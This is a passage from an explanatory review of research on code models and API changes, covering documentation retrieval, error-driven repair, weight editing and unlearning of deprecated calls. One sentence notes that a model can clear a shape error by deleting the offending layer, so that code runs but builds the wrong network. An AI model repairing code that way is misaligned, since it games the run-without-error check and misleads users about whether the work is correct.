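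These gains involved no new information, so the 282 additional snippets had previously failed because the page was not used properly. They account for about 22% of the failures that remained with documentation. It is less clear what the checks repaired, because one of them concerns valid Python, which has nothing to do with API changes, and the researchers sorted the failures by type only after adding both instructions. They also never tried self-reflection without chain-of-thought.

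### Documentation for writing and for repair

In *DeepGroundRepair*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly test retrieval combined with debugging, though on neural network code rather than version changes. They gave six open models, with 3 to 27 billion weights, 100 plain-language descriptions of networks to build in TensorFlow, PyTorch and PaddlePaddle, a less common library from China. They measured the share of programs that ran without error.

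They ran each model with and without ten retrieved documentation entries, and with and without one round of repair based on the error report. The last column is for their own system.

| Library | No help (%) | Retrieved pages (%) | Debugging (%) | Pages and debugging (%) | DeepGroundRepair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 37.8 | 36.7 | 51.2 | 49.0 | 58.2 |
| PyTorch | 17.0 | 22.7 | 26.5 | 31.3 | 41.2 |
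| PaddlePaddle | 12.2 | 8.3 | 19.5 | 17.8 | 31.5 |

On TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, the documentation pages made results worse, with or without debugging. Poor retrieval explains this well. The ten retrieved entries contained 3.3% of the functions a TensorFlow task needed and 1.0% for PaddlePaddle, compared with 20.9% for PyTorch. The task descriptions cover network structure, while the documentation describes single functions. On PyTorch, where the search worked a little, the pages alone gained 5.7 points, debugging alone 9.5, and both together 14.3, nearly the sum of the separate gains. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that pages and error messages repair largely different failures.

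DeepGroundRepair changes both steps. To write code, the model first predicts which library functions it will need, and a program checks whether each one exists in the installed library. If it does, BM25 looks up its documentation entry by name. If it doesn't, an embedding search finds the real function closest in meaning. For example, when a model predicted `torch.nn.functional.add`, which doesn't exist, the search returned `torch.add`. The retrieved entries covered 62% to 94% of the needed functions, depending on the model and library.

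The repair step deals mainly with shape mismatches. Neural networks compute with tensors, which are arrays of numbers in several dimensions, and each layer has to accept the shape the previous layer produces. In one failed program, a layer expected 25,088 numbers and received 401,408. The documentation explains the parameter, `in_features`, but cannot give its value, which depends on the rest of the program. In 120 failures that the researchers labelled by hand, the error report pointed to the wrong place 94% of the time, usually to the layer that crashed instead of the setting that caused the crash.

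The system therefore traces the shapes through the program, works backwards to the faulty call and blanks out the suspect parameters. It found the faulty call in 82.5% of labelled cases. The model then fills in the blanks, using the actual shapes written beside the code. When two branches of a network have to merge, the system also retrieves the parameter descriptions and the formulas that relate parameters to output shape, and a small solver checks the values the model proposes.

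The paper's headline improvement of 85.3% is a relative gain averaged over all four comparison methods, two of which do no repair. Compared with the best of the four on each library, the gain was 7 percentage points on TensorFlow, 10 on PyTorch and 12 on PaddlePaddle. Ma and colleagues also tested two of the models with parts of the system removed. Documentation again mattered most for PaddlePaddle, the library the models knew least. Without the documentation used for writing code, the share of programs that ran fell from 34.5% to 18% on PaddlePaddle and by 5.5 points on TensorFlow, but rose by 2 points on PyTorch.

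Removing both the shape information and the documentation for repair caused a larger drop, between 12 and 18 points on every library. Most of that drop probably comes from losing the shape information, because the system retrieves documentation for repair only in the branch-merging cases, and it repaired none of those completely for PyTorch and PaddlePaddle.

A program that runs may still build the wrong network. A model can remove a shape error by deleting the layer that causes it. The researchers' only check was whether a repair left the number of lines unchanged, which is a weak substitute for tests. About 95% of their system's repairs did, compared with about 80% under ordinary debugging.

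### Editing the model's weights

The remaining remedies target the old usage directly. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten model-editing methods, which change a small part of what a model has learned without retraining it. They started from the 145 pairs of deprecated and replacement APIs that Wang and colleagues had compiled, and collected code on which a model wrote the deprecated call in all three attempts. The models were small, with 1.3 to 3 billion weights.

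The best method, AdaLoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and trains small added matrices on the corrected line of code, with more capacity for the parts of the model that matter more. It taught the new call reliably but also disturbed unrelated code. Only about half of the model's API calls there stayed as they had been. Lin and colleagues therefore restricted the edit to certain layers. For each API they scored every layer by how strongly its weights affect the correct answer:

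$$S_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{i,j}}\right)^2$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on the new API's name, and $w_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th of the $n$ editable weights in layer $i$. Layers that score high for every API presumably hold general knowledge, so the method skips them and edits only layers that score high specifically for the API in question.

The researchers compared this version, AdaLoRA-L, with ReplaceAPI, an earlier method by Wang and colleagues that leaves the model unchanged. ReplaceAPI scans the output for listed deprecated names, cuts the code off at the first one, inserts its replacement and has the model continue from there. The ranges cover the three models.

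| Test | AdaLoRA-L (%) | ReplaceAPI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New API name, in the code used for the edit | 98–99 | 98 |
| New API name, in a reworded version of that code | 82–93 | 66–84 |
| New API name, in other code with the same old call | 74–84 | 97–98 |
| API call unchanged, in unrelated code | 80–88 | 86–99 |
| Whole line correct, in the code used for the edit | 64–92 | 13–23 |
| Whole line correct, in other code with the same old call | 10–21 | 14–23 |

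Lin and colleagues conclude that editing is better at producing calls with correct parameters. The last two rows support this only for the code on which the edit was trained, where the model had seen the right line. In other code, the edited models got the whole line right no more often than ReplaceAPI did. Exact matching can reject correct lines, but the edited models seem to have learned the new API name better than its arguments. Neither method uses documentation, so the comparison doesn't show whether editing works better than putting documentation in the prompt.

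### Removing the old call

An edit pushes the model towards one replacement, although a programmer could often continue the code in several ways. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model completed the same function five times. One completion used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement `torch.linalg.norm`, and three used other functions to check whether an object was close to its goal. Machine unlearning makes the deprecated call less likely without pushing the model towards a particular alternative.

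The researchers compared eight unlearning methods on three models with up to 3 billion weights, using more than 7,000 cases in which a model had written the deprecated call. The methods that suppressed deprecated calls most aggressively also damaged other code, and the gentler methods left more of those calls in place. The best compromise was gradient difference, which trains the model not to produce code with the deprecated call while training it normally on code it should keep.

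Unlearning can stop a model from writing an old call, but it doesn't teach the new one. If the replacement came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, the model still needs the documentation. Liu and colleagues found that APIs deprecated after a model's cutoff were considerably harder to unlearn, probably because the model had only seen them as current. Lin and colleagues found a smaller effect, with edits for six such APIs carrying over slightly less well to other code.

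### What it costs to keep a model current

Editing a model takes little computing time. AdaLoRA-L took 3.8 seconds per edit on average, after a one-time search for the layers to edit that took one to about three minutes per model. The edited models wrote code about twice as fast as ReplaceAPI, which has to regenerate part of the output.

Upkeep is the larger burden. Editing and unlearning both need access to the weights, so users of closed models can't use them. Both also need someone to list the changes first. The two studies share 145 verified pairs, and Lin and colleagues note that adding new APIs would mean collecting new pairs by hand. He and Xiao found 830 pairs in 33 Python libraries. Each release adds more, and developers would have to repeat the work for every model they use.

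Permanently editing a model can also make it wrong for some of the code it works on. A project that still runs seaborn 0.12 needs `bw`, and a model edited to write `bw_method` would break that project. With documentation in the prompt, the developer only has to supply the page for the installed version.
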